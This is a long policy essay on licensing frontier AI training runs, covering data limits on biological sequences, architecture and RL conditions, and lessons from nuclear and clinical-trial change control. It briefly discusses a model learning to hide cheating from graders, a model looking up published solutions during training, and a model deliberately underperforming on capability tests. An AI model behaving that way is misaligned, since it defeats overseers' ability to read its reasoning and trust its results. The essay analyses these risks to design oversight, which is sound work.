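The four broad shares in the illustrative plan describe the run reasonably well, but they give almost no information about its most hazardous ingredient, biological sequences (strings of letters that stand for DNA, RNA or proteins). These sequences make up 30 billion of the 3 trillion maths and science tokens. The developer could replace 270 billion tokens of mathematics with more sequences, which would increase the sequences tenfold and leave the maths and science share at exactly 10 per cent. Even a change of one percentage point in that share would amount to 300 billion tokens, ten times the whole allowance for sequences.

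Hazardous material therefore needs a separate limit:

> Web pages shall make up 60 per cent of pretraining tokens, code 20 per cent, maths and science 10 per cent and other sources 10 per cent, each within its stated tolerance. Biological sequences, from whatever source, shall make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the tokens in any stage of training and no more than 30 billion tokens in total.

The percentage limit has to apply to each stage of training because developers save their most valuable data for the end. Thirty billion tokens are 0.1 per cent of the whole run. If the developer put them all into a final cooldown of 1 trillion tokens, they would make up 3 per cent of the data in that stage, when good data tends to help most. The absolute limit stops the allowance from growing with the size of the run. If the regulator later let the developer train on 40 trillion tokens, a percentage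 limit alone would raise the allowance for sequences to 40 billion without a separate decision.

The condition should limit the total number of tokens the model is trained on, including repeats, because 3 billion distinct tokens shown ten times are 30 billion tokens of training. The developer should also report how much of the data was distinct. Counting letters of DNA instead of tokens would keep the limit the same if the developer changed the tokeniser (the software that splits the sequence into tokens). If the developer switched from one letter per token to four, the same 30 billion tokens would hold four times as much sequence.

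Sorting data by source is easy, but the label "web pages" gives little information about what 18 trillion tokens contain. If only 0.05 per cent of them were biological sequences that a filter had missed, they would come to 9 billion tokens, nearly a third of the allowance. The words "from whatever source" require the developer to look for sequences in all its data and count any it finds as science. It would need an automatic classifier to do this, so the licence should also specify the classifier and how often it may miss a sequence in tests.

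A limit on sequence data could still miss a paper that explains in prose how to make a virus spread more easily, so the developer also needs a list of subjects or publications to exclude. These exclusions have to cover RL tasks and any documents the model can retrieve while attempting them. Otherwise the developer could filter a paper out of pretraining and then give the model an exercise on it. Testing the model's biological knowledge would help catch what the filters miss.

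### Architecture

An architecture condition could describe the model exactly, down to its smallest component. Checking it would be simple, but the Marin team would have broken such a condition when it added QK-norm to stop its training from failing. The alternative is for the developer to list in advance the variants it might need:

> The model shall be a transformer with 300 billion active parameters and the total parameter count stated in the plan. The licensee may make any change on the attached list and shall record when it does so. It shall not add any means for the model to reason over repeated steps without writing them out.

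The condition covers both total and active parameters because a developer could double the total without increasing compute under the 6 × N × D rule, and the larger model could store more knowledge.

The last sentence protects oversight. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who read it can sometimes spot a plan to cheat. If the developer changed the architecture so that more of this reasoning happened inside the network, a safety argument that relied on reading it would fail, even if the model were no more capable.

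Apart from these points, architecture is a poor guide to danger, so the condition should be light. Its main weakness is that the list of variants will go out of date. An engineer may need a technique published a month after the approval, or may combine two harmless variants that work unusually well together. For anything not on the list, the developer could train two small models, one with the change and one without, and send the regulator the results. A large gain in performance would justify a closer look, while a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because Microsoft AI found that small-scale tests had picked the wrong data mixture for a larger model.

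Numerical precision can matter as much as the layout. Some experimental models store each weight in a single bit. Erben and colleagues calculate from energy use that the 6 in 6 × N × D could fall as low as 0.16 for large models of this kind. This would reduce the pretraining compute counted in the illustrative plan from 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^24. The European Commission avoids the problem by counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, and a licence should do the same.

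### Training methods

Although a developer can't list every RL task in advance, it can list the types of task, the sources of reward and the tools the model may use:

> The licensee shall train the model only on the listed types of task and reward it only from the listed sources. The model shall have no access to the internet and no tools beyond those listed. The licensee may restrict access further at any time. No person, model or program that scores the model's attempts, or selects them for training, shall have access to the model's reasoning.

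This condition controls which skills the model is trained on and what it can access during that training. It also lets the developer close a loophole immediately, as Microsoft AI did when its model looked up published solutions.

However, task labels can be interpreted broadly. "Software repair" could include finding a security flaw and attacking the program to prove the flaw is real, which teaches hacking skills. The list of task types should define what each type excludes as well as what it includes, and the developer should give the regulator sample tasks of each type. Exceptions to the internet ban should be just as precise. "Access for installing software" might mean access to one approved archive or to much of the web, so the licence should name the permitted sites.

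The commitment to keep a model's reasoning away from graders removes the direct pressure on the model to leave cheating out of that reasoning. If a grader marks a model down for writing "I will cheat on this test", the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may only learn to stop writing about it. In the second case, the developer has lost a valuable warning sign and may not know it.

A developer could still put indirect pressure on the reasoning by collecting the model's successful attempts, having another model discard the ones with alarming reasoning, and training on the rest. No grader would score the reasoning, but training would still favour attempts that look innocent, so the wording covers selection as well as scoring. It would also forbid a common penalty for long answers if the program that applies the penalty could read the reasoning. A developer could keep the penalty by giving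 the program only a word count.

A condition that keeps a model's reasoning from the grader is easy to break by accident, since one wrong setting can send the grader the full text. The developer should occasionally plant a harmless marker in the reasoning and check that it never reaches the grader. Even then, models may learn to hide their intentions for reasons unrelated to grading, so the condition preserves the reasoning as evidence but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

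### Three degrees of binding

If every line of these conditions bound the developer equally, the regulator would spend its time on batch sizes. US nuclear licences avoid this by sorting a plant's commitments into tiers, and a training licence could use three degrees of binding:

- **Fixed:** the developer may not change the item unless the regulator agrees first.
- **Free within a tolerance band:** the developer may move within a stated range, or choose from a stated list, without asking.
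- **Recorded only:** the developer may change the item freely but must log what it did and when.

European law already comes close to the third degree for all four items. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, training process, data and compute, update that documentation throughout the model's life, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt. The law requires providers to describe what they did, but not to follow a plan.

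An item should be fixed if the safety argument would fail without it and the developer can reasonably settle it before starting. If the argument depends only on an item's approximate value, the condition should set a band of permitted values.

| Item in the illustrative plan | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute and total compute | Tolerance band | The capability forecast depends on scale but is only approximate |
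| RL compute | Its own tolerance band | The number of attempts is hard to predict, and a small addition can improve the model a lot |
| Number of pretraining tokens | Recorded only | With the parameter count fixed, the compute band already limits it |
| Active and total parameters | Fixed | The developer knows them before it starts, and changing them usually means starting again |
| Detailed architecture | Tolerance band, in the form of a list of variants | Engineers may need a variant to rescue a failing run |
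| Broad data shares | Tolerance band | Developers adjust them routinely, and small shifts rarely affect the safety argument |
| Biological sequences | Fixed upper limit | The safety argument relies on it, and small amounts may matter |
| Types of RL task and sources of reward | Fixed | A new type can teach a skill that nobody assessed |
| Individual RL tasks | Recorded only | The choice depends on how the model is progressing |
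| Internet and tool access | Fixed, with freedom to tighten | Containment depends on it |
| Keeping reasoning from graders | Fixed | Tests may not reveal the damage afterwards |
| Batch size, learning rate and chips | Recorded only | Engineers change them often, usually with little effect on safety |

The compute entries are the most debatable. Setting a range for total compute, with a firm upper limit, keeps most of the protection of a fixed total and leaves room for repairs, though the width of the range must be decided separately. A regulator worried mainly about scale would prefer a fixed total, which would also be simple to explain to the public. But some restarts use extra compute without producing a more capable model, so a fixed total would give engineers a reason to leave faults unrepaired.

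Timing is another reason to use bands. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers settle the rough architecture and quantity of data one to three months before training, finish their scaling experiments in the last two to six weeks, and have a final configuration only days to two weeks before the start. A regulator that needed a month to review a plan would have to receive it before the final experiments. If the plan fixed every item, the developer would need to amend it before the run began.

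The "recorded only" items still need some enforcement, because the log may be the only way to reconstruct how the model was trained if a dispute arises later. A missing or false entry should therefore count as a breach, even when the change needed no approval.

### The case against binding inputs

Some critics think it is a mistake to regulate training inputs at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute was always a rough proxy for danger and is becoming a worse one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason before answering. It clearly outperformed every other frontier model, especially in mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models in both areas, and Ball and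 Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The same o1 model also does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. A developer could therefore follow its training plan exactly and still make the finished model more capable by running it on more chips.

Better algorithms weaken the proxy further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a training run would achieve as much as one 16 times as large did three years earlier. Specialised training can also improve a model with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics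 test rose from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more compute.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that regulators built their rules on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, which only a few rich companies can afford and which outsiders can see coming. If progress comes from reasoning methods instead, more companies may reach the frontier by more varied routes, and the rules will become less effective just as the risks grow. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when researchers disagreed about whether pretraining was running out of good data. His argument applies even if pretraining still works, provided that other methods now matter a great deal too.

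Ball and Ramakrishnan add that every definition of training compute invites disputes. They ask whether a developer should count a restart twice, how it should treat a model that keeps learning after release, and whether a small model should count as a large one if a large model discovered its architecture. A regulator can answer these questions, but developers will then have a reason to design around the answers, and inspectors will spend their time on accounting disputes that don't improve safety.

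Some would apply the law to the developer instead. It would cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever techniques the company uses. The regulator could then look at the company's activities as a whole, including things no training plan covers, such as how it protects valuable algorithms and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. Others would tie rules to measured capabilities, so that a developer's obligations would increase if its model could help to make a weapon, however the model acquired that ability.

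Much of this is right, and it rules out a licence that binds only compute, but it is a weaker objection to a plan that also binds data and methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with which companies the law should cover. They take no position on what it should require of them, and they accept that some requirements might concern particular models. A law could identify frontier developers by their spending rather than by a compute threshold, and then require each of them to file training plans.

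Compute also works better as a proxy in a plan than in a statute. A fixed statutory threshold has to separate dangerous models from safe ones across the whole industry for years, while a compute condition only has to hold one developer to one forecast for a few months. The developer usually bases that forecast on its own earlier models. At the nine-month doubling rate, three months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about a quarter more compute. If the developer adopted a much better method halfway through, the conditions on methods and architecture should reveal the change.

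There is also nothing better to observe before the model exists. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, and an inspector can check it later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute on these grounds, but only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that no one has found a better technical proxy, and that experts still disagree about which model properties would be dangerous and how to measure them.

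Once training is under way, the regulator can pair the inputs with capability checkpoints, at which the developer stops and tests the model:

> The licensee shall test the model for the listed capabilities at the end of pretraining, before it first gives the model tools, and after each stage of reinforcement learning. If a result exceeds the forecast in the safety case by more than the stated margin, the licensee shall not continue until the regulator agrees.

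Capability tests would catch a run in which every input matched the plan but the model still turned out more capable than expected. But they have weaknesses too. A base model may fail a test because it doesn't follow instructions, even though it has the knowledge, so the developer would have to give a copy some brief further training first. A more advanced model might underperform deliberately. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves observe that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish while it is still in training, which is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. Tests might miss a hidden ability, but the log could still show that the developer had added ten times the permitted quantity of biological data.

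Conditions on training inputs and checkpoints don't cover changes made after training. A developer could later make the model considerably more dangerous, without changing its weights, by giving it more computing time for each task or connecting it to new tools. The regulator would have to control those changes through conditions on how the developer uses the model.

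## How nuclear regulators control changes to an approved design

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each US nuclear plant on the basis of a particular design. Over the decades a plant runs, its owner replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and installs new software, and the NRC could not review every such change. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, introduced a rule to deal with this in 1962. Engineers call it 50.59, after its place in the federal regulations. The rule lets the licensee make a change without asking the NRC if the NRC's reasons for approving the plant still hold. The licensee makes the first judgement on whether they do.

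### Screening a change

The baseline for that judgement is the plant's final safety analysis report. It describes the equipment, the performance each part must achieve, and the calculations showing that the plant would cope with various accidents. It also covers operating procedures, including the operator response times used in the calculations.

Suppose a licensee wants to fit a new type of bearing to a cooling pump. Its engineers first decide whether this counts as a "change". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. The safety report may not mention bearings, but it describes what the pump must do. If the new bearings could affect that, the engineers have to evaluate them.

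The bearing example comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the current version of the rule. Replacing a part with an equivalent one doesn't count as a change. Neither does taking a component out of service for maintenance, although the NRC treats a prolonged absence the same as removing the component.

The rule treats safety calculations as part of the plant, so it controls changes to them too. Otherwise, a licensee could revise its safety analysis to give itself more leeway, update the report, and then show that a later equipment change satisfied the revised analysis. The NRC was also wary of evaluating several changes together, because an improvement in one could hide a loss of safety in another. It accepted that engineers sometimes have to consider linked changes as a group, and left the details to guidance.

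If the new bearings count as a change, the engineers next check the technical specifications. These are operating limits that form part of the licence, such as the minimum number of pumps that must be working while the reactor runs. A change that would require different technical specifications always needs a licence amendment, however safe it is.

### The eight criteria

A change that passes the check on technical specifications still needs an amendment if it meets any one of eight criteria. In plain words, the licensee must go to the NRC if the change would:

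1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely
3. more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report
4. more than minimally increase the dose from a malfunction of important equipment
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover
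7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies.

Under the eighth criterion, a licensee may adjust a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to a different method that the NRC has approved for that use.

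Deciding whether a change makes accidents or equipment failures more than minimally more likely takes engineering judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected an effect on accident frequency to count as more than minimal only if it was discernible and attributable to the change. If the equipment still meets its design requirements, a licensee can usually show that any increase in the likelihood of a malfunction is no more than minimal. A change would fail this test if it pushed the stress in a pipe above the engineering code's limit or removed a backup system that the licensee had committed to keep.

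A minimal increase in radiation dose can be defined numerically. Most people who commented on the NRC's options preferred to define it as up to 10 per cent of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline, and industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed uses this measure. The licensee therefore has less freedom to make changes as the calculated dose approaches the guideline. If an accident would give someone 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the guideline is 25 rem, a change may add up to 2 rem. If the calculated dose is already 24 rem, a change may add only 0.1 rem.

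Small changes can still accumulate, because the licensee compares each one with the current plant, not the plant the NRC first licensed. Seven successive changes that each used the full 10 per cent of the remaining gap would leave 0.9^7, or 48 per cent, of the original gap, though no number of such changes could close it completely.

### Who decides, and who finds out

If none of the criteria applies, the licensee can fit the bearings without telling the NRC first. It must write an evaluation explaining why the change needed no amendment. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of tests and changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. A company building a plant under a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must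 report every six months until the NRC makes the findings that allow the plant to operate.

*Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), an NRC staff paper, stresses that the rule determines which changes need NRC review, not whether they are safe. A change that needs approval may be safe, and an engineer who refers it to the NRC isn't admitting otherwise. This makes it easier for the licensee to refer changes honestly. The licensee still has an incentive to find that no approval is needed, because a licence amendment takes time and money.

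If an amendment would involve a "significant" increase in the probability or consequences of an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must complete any hearing before granting it. The NRC deliberately set the threshold for requiring approval, a more than "minimal" increase, well below "significant". Changes between the two thresholds need approval, but the NRC need not wait for a hearing to finish before granting it.

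Hearings can take a long time. Under rules the NRC published in November 2026, contested amendments will generally follow a track designed for 12-month schedules, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The hypothetical 35-day training run described earlier would end while such a case was still in its early stages.

A licensee may install and test new equipment while it waits for the NRC to approve the equipment's use, provided that the installation and testing don't need approval themselves. If the NRC then refuses, the licensee bears the cost. This arrangement makes sense when preparation is slow and can be separated from the hazardous step.

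### Millstone and the failure of the old test

Until the 1999 reform, a licensee needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". One existed if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", a new type of accident or malfunction might become possible, or the change reduced a margin of safety defined in the basis for a technical specification. As written, these tests were stricter than the present ones, but the NRC and the industry had interpreted them differently for years.

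The disagreement became acute after the NRC recognised in 1995 that Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut had been refuelling in a way that its safety report did not support. Operators had routinely moved the reactor's entire core into the storage pool, while the analysis assumed that they would normally move about a third of it. The NRC began reviewing how licensees across the country were using 50.59.

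The reviewers found that the words "may be increased" caused much of the trouble. The staff read them to mean that engineers had to seek approval even if they were only unsure whether an accident had become more likely. But the original licensing reviews had placed accidents only in broad categories, such as those that might happen once in a plant's lifetime, so there was no precise starting figure to compare a tiny change with.

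The staff held that even a small increase in radiation doses above the figure in the safety report needed approval. Industry guidance from 1989, on which many licensees had based their programmes, allowed some increases. Thompson warned that a licensee who followed that guidance could face enforcement action. The third test was also unclear, because engineers disagreed about where to look for the margin of safety and from what point to measure a reduction.

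The review also found that licensees had not always updated their safety reports to include plant changes made in response to new safety requirements, and that the NRC had not made them do so. Later changes to the same equipment could then escape evaluation because the report didn't describe it. Some licensees wanted to delete material they considered unnecessary, which could have had the same effect.

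A scandal about a plant that had departed from its analysis led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to loosen the threshold. The Commission concluded that a strict reading of the old rule had imposed a significant burden with no clear benefit to safety. It replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", and replaced the margin-of-safety test with the criteria on barriers and methods of calculation. It also defined "change" so that licensees could screen out trivial ones.

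Industry was heavily represented among those who commented on the proposal. Of the 60 commenters, 35 were utilities with power reactors and only six were individuals. Forty endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main association. But the NRC did not rely on convenience alone. It had built conservative assumptions into its dose limits and accident calculations, so a very small increase was unlikely to alter its original conclusion that a plant was safe. Thompson's paper, written before the reform, found problems with only a small subset of the changes that licensees evaluated.

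The staff also had to decide how to treat a plant that already differed from its safety report. Under the position Thompson describes, the NRC expected the licensee to correct such a discrepancy promptly. If the licensee let a suitable opportunity pass, the NRC would treat the discrepancy as a change the licensee had chosen to make, and would expect an evaluation. If the discrepancy turned out to need approval, a running plant would not normally have to shut down, provided that its essential equipment worked and the licensee applied for an amendment within days. Once the plant had stopped, it could not restart until the licensee had corrected the discrepancy or obtained approval.

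### The San Onofre steam generators

The rule's best-known difficult case since the reform arose at the San Onofre plant in California. In 2010 and 2011 its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in both working reactors. A steam generator passes hot, radioactive water through thousands of thin tubes to boil the clean water around them, so the tube walls are one of the barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new generators with more tubes than the old ones, a different alloy and different internal supports.

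Edison evaluated the replacement under 50.59 and decided that the generators themselves did not need a licence amendment. It did obtain amendments for the technical specifications that the new equipment affected.

On 31 January 2012, less than a year after Unit 3 had restarted, one of its tubes leaked. Inspectors found that tubes had vibrated against one another and worn thin. Mitsubishi's computer model had badly underestimated the speed of the steam flowing past the tubes. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close the plant.

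An NRC inspection team concluded in 2012 that Edison had reviewed the main design changes properly under 50.59, given how the safety report described the original generators. But the team questioned whether two changes in calculation methods should have had approval. In 2014, the NRC's Inspector General reported that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to identify weaknesses in Edison's evaluation.

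An amendment review might not have prevented the leak, because the fault lay in a supplier's calculation and NRC reviewers would have had to challenge that calculation to find it. It seems clearer that a licensee can largely follow the procedure and still install a seriously defective design. Under the eight criteria, engineers compare a change with the existing safety analysis. If that analysis barely covers tube vibration, or if the new calculation is wrong, the comparison may not reveal the defect.

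### Tiers in a certified design

Newer plants can use a standard design that the NRC has certified. The certification process, known as Part 52, dates from 1989 and was meant to let companies build the same reactor many times without repeating the review. The NRC therefore had to control changes more tightly than at older plants, whose designs were largely unique. It divided the design information into tiers.

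| Tier | Contents | What a licensee needs to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Main design descriptions, and the inspections and tests that prove the plant matches them | An exemption from the NRC |
| Tier 2* | Selected details that the NRC wanted to control without putting them in Tier 1 | A licence amendment, whatever the effect on safety |
| Tier 2 | Most of the detail that an older plant would put in its safety report | Nothing, if the change passes a test like 50.59; otherwise an amendment |

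A licensee can obtain these permissions only for its own plant. The NRC has to amend the certification by rulemaking to change Tier 1 for every plant that uses the design. Some Tier 2* items become ordinary Tier 2 once the plant first reaches full power, because the extra control is less useful after that.

In 2012, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noticed a troubling gap in the test for the lowest tier. For severe accidents, those in which the fuel melts, the test covered features that deal with molten fuel after it has escaped the reactor vessel, but not all of those that work earlier. In the worst case, a licensee could have permanently removed an important safety feature without approval, because none of the criteria covered the accident it was there to control. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rule changes proposed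 in July 2026, would extend the test to all severe accidents.

### Two hundred amendments at Vogtle

Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, are the only reactors to have gone from a Part 52 licence to commercial operation. The NRC licensed them in February 2012. During construction, which lasted more than a decade, it approved nearly 200 licence amendments, an average of more than one a month. Some also came with exemptions from Tier 1.

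Many of these requests had little to do with safety. The AP1000 certification had put a lot of material in Tier 2*, including whole documents. The licensee, Southern Nuclear, once needed an amendment to edit a bibliography because the entire document containing it was Tier 2*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now admits that it would put less in the category if it certified the design again. Two later designs have no Tier 2* information.

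In August 2014 Southern Nuclear asked to apply the ordinary Tier 2 test to Tier 2* information, but it withdrew the request that December. In 2016 the NRC reclassified the fire-protection material as Tier 2. Southern Nuclear tried again in December 2017, and nine months later the NRC agreed to a licence condition that allowed it to use the Tier 2 test for Tier 2* changes, with nine extra criteria to identify changes that still needed NRC review. The licences also included a faster route for urgent work. The company could file a preliminary request and, if the NRC had no objection, continue building at its own risk while the agency considered the full amendment.

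The delay caused by the amendments is hard to estimate. The two units entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, but the project had much larger problems, including the bankruptcy of Westinghouse in 2017. Staff from Southern Nuclear, which had to file the amendment requests, told a public meeting in 2023 that the Tier 2* requirements were "not overly burdensome", although they would have preferred one process for all the company's plants. The stronger criticism is that NRC reviewers spent time on bibliographies that they could have spent reviewing equipment.

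The NRC also had to consider standardisation. For each Tier 1 exemption at Vogtle, it had to weigh the reasons for the change against any loss of safety from making the plant less like others of its type. It never rejected an exemption on that ground alone, and it now proposes to drop the test.

### Departing from the licence in an emergency

A separate rule, 50.54(x), covers emergencies that leave no time for these procedures. It permits a licensee to depart from a licence condition or technical specification when the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action that would protect it as well is immediately apparent. A senior operator who holds an NRC licence must approve the action first. The plant must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, and always within an hour.

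The exception covers only protection of the public, so an operator couldn't use it to save expensive equipment or avoid an inconvenient shutdown. It also leaves the decision to a person in the control room whose qualifications the NRC has already checked. Few AI developers would have an equivalent person on shift when a training run goes wrong.

### The rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the change rules are part of that work. Some of the new rules are final and others are proposals.

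Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), provides an optional route for licensing reactors of any type. The final rule took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Part 53 drops the names Tier 1 and Tier 2 but keeps a similar division between information the NRC has certified and information it has not.

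Part 53's counterpart to 50.59 is the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*. A licensee still needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications. But instead of 50.59's tests of minimal increase, the first criterion in Part 53 is whether a chain of events would become significant to the plant's overall risk when it wasn't before. A licensee could therefore make a minor accident noticeably more frequent and still satisfy that criterion, as long as the accident still contributed little to the overall risk. This should direct attention to the changes that matter most, but it only works if the plant has a good numerical model of its risks.

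Part 53 carries over the older test for whether an amendment raises a significant hazard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of amendment* also still requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences, such as a large increase in the radiation a plant releases. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) issued guidance on a risk-informed method of evaluating changes, intended for any type of reactor.

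The July 2026 proposal would give existing plants another, optional way to satisfy the first two criteria of 50.59. A licensee could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different combinations of failures would lead to disaster. If the estimated rise in the frequency of reactor core damage, and of a large early release of radioactive material, were very small, the licensee could treat the increase as minimal. It would also have to maintain its safety margins and its independent layers of protection. In 1999 the NRC declined to allow this, partly because the available figures were meant for changes its own staff would review.

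The proposal would also relax the eighth criterion, under which a licensee may need an amendment to switch to a better computer model of its reactor. These models have improved greatly since licensees wrote the safety reports for older plants. The NRC would instead approve a licensee's programme for testing its models against evidence and estimating their errors, and the licensee could then change methods within that programme without further approval. This would remove an obstacle to better analysis, but San Onofre is a reason for caution. The computer model there was new and wrong, and a review of the company's process would have helped only if that process had caught the error.

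Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he hoped the commission would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Until then, the eight criteria remain in force. It is uncertain whether the agency will have enough staff to supervise a more permissive system. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency has been losing staff unusually fast, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were the most senior and experienced.

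### What a training licence could borrow

The division of labour would carry over well to AI training. Engineers can't wait for a regulator every time the loss jumps, so the developer has to make the first judgement on most changes. It should write down its reasons before acting, as a nuclear licensee does, and keep them where an inspector can find them. The reporting interval would need to be far shorter, because a summary every 24 months could arrive after the developer had released and replaced the model.

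A developer should keep the declared plan up to date, because an inspector can't judge the next change against a description that is already wrong. But the regulator should also keep the original plan and check how far the current one has departed from it in total. Otherwise a developer could end up with a very different training run through a series of changes that each looked minor.

The rule on methods of calculation may be the most useful one to copy. If an AI developer swapped its biological-weapons test for an easier one halfway through training, the swap would not change the model, but it would weaken the regulator's reason for approving the run. A plan that covers only compute, data and architecture would not cover that swap.

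The experience at Vogtle suggests keeping the list of fixed items short and choosing each one separately. If a regulator made an entire description of the training data binding because one paragraph mattered, it would soon have to approve corrections to the rest of the description. Letting developers prepare for a change at their own risk would work for training too, because a developer could assemble and filter a new dataset while the regulator decided whether to allow training on it.

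The eight criteria are much harder to transfer to AI training. Six of them depend on a list of accidents and malfunctions that engineers have studied for decades, with agreed methods for estimating the consequences. Clinical-trial regulators, who also approve plans for work whose results are unknown, have no such list. An AI safety case contains only a rough forecast of what the model will be able to do, and it may omit the most important way the run could go wrong because nobody thought of it.

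The word "minimal" is also hard to apply to AI training. A nuclear licensee may treat a change as minimal when it can't discern an effect on accident frequency, which is reasonable because the original analysis contains generous margins. An AI developer may be unable to discern an effect simply because nobody knows how to measure it. The pre-1999 rule required approval when an effect was uncertain, which was too strict for a well-understood reactor. Under that rule, an AI developer would need approval for almost every change to the data or the reinforcement learning tasks.

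## How medical regulators handle changes to an approved study

A clinical trial resembles a training run more closely than a power station does. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, describes the study in advance in a protocol, but runs it to find out what the drug will do. When the sponsor wants to change the protocol, regulators consider whether the change could harm participants or make the evidence unreliable.

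### The American rule

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees drug trials in three main phases. In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people to find out which doses are safe. In Phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. In Phase 3, they measure its benefits and risks in more detail, in up to several thousand patients.

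The rule on changes is section 312.30 of title 21 in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. During Phase 1, a sponsor must file an amendment for any change that significantly affects the safety of the subjects. In Phases 2 and 3 it must also file one for a change that significantly affects the scope of the investigation or its scientific quality. The rule's examples include:

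- any increase in a subject's dose, or in the length of exposure, beyond the current protocol
- a significant increase in the number of subjects
- a significant change in design, such as adding or dropping a control group (the group that doesn't receive the new drug)
- adding a test meant to detect or reduce a side effect, or dropping a test that monitors safety

Any increase in the dose needs an amendment, but an increase in the number of subjects needs one only if it is significant. A sponsor must also file an amendment to add a safety test. One good reason for this is that a new test often means the sponsor has begun to suspect a side effect, and the FDA would want to know that.

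Phase 1 protocols can also be looser, giving precise details only for elements critical to safety, such as the monitoring of vital signs, and outlining the rest. The sponsor can wait until its annual report to tell the FDA about design changes that don't affect critical safety assessments. The regulations are similarly flexible about manufacturing. The FDA expects a sponsor to change how it makes the drug as the research progresses, and doesn't expect final specifications until the end.

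A sponsor can make most changes once it has submitted the amendment to the FDA and an institutional review board has approved it. The board reviews the ethics and risks of research on people. The two steps can happen in either order, and the sponsor doesn't have to wait for the FDA to reply. A sponsor that wants comments from the FDA should ask for them and list its questions, according to FDA's *IND Application Reporting*. The FDA can still stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold.

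The exception is a change intended to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects. The sponsor can make it at once and notify the FDA and the board afterwards.

### European and British rules

Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a sponsor needs approval for a "substantial modification", which is any change likely to have a substantial effect on the subjects' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the trial's data. Either effect is enough, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Step-by-step guide how to evaluate a substantial modification clinical trial application*. Because the test includes rights as well as safety, it could cover a new consent form that left out important information, even if the drug was no more dangerous.

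*Types of modifications*, from CCMO, the Dutch authority for research on people, confirms that the sponsor decides whether a change is substantial. The sponsor can report most smaller changes with its next substantial one.

The European procedure takes much longer than the American one. Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 gives the lead country 6 days to check that an application is complete and 38 days to assess it. Each country involved then has 5 days to issue its decision, for a total of 49 days. Questions to the sponsor can add 31 days, and for some products, such as gene therapies, the lead country can take another 50 days to consult experts. If a developer had to follow this timetable and applied for a change on the first day of the invented 35-day training run, the run would finish two weeks before the 49-day deadline.

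The deadlines bind regulators as well as sponsors. If the lead country misses its deadline for checking an application, the law treats the application as complete. If a country doesn't issue its decision on time, the conclusion of the lead country's assessment generally becomes that country's decision. Changes that concern only national matters, such as recruitment arrangements, count as approved if the country doesn't respond in time. These rules protect sponsors from slow regulators, but in AI training similar rules could let a dangerous change through because an understaffed agency hadn't read the application.

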